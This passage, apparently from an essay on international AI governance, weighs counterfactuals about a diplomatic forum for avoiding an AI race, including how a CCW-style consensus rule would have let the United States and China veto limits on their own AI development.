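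These advantages were all present at once, so one case isn't enough to separate their effects. A forum for race avoidance might have produced talks even without an established campaign or existing law, but diplomats would have had more trouble agreeing on what to discuss. If the forum had copied the CCW's consensus rule, the United States and China could each have vetoed any limit on their own development of AI.
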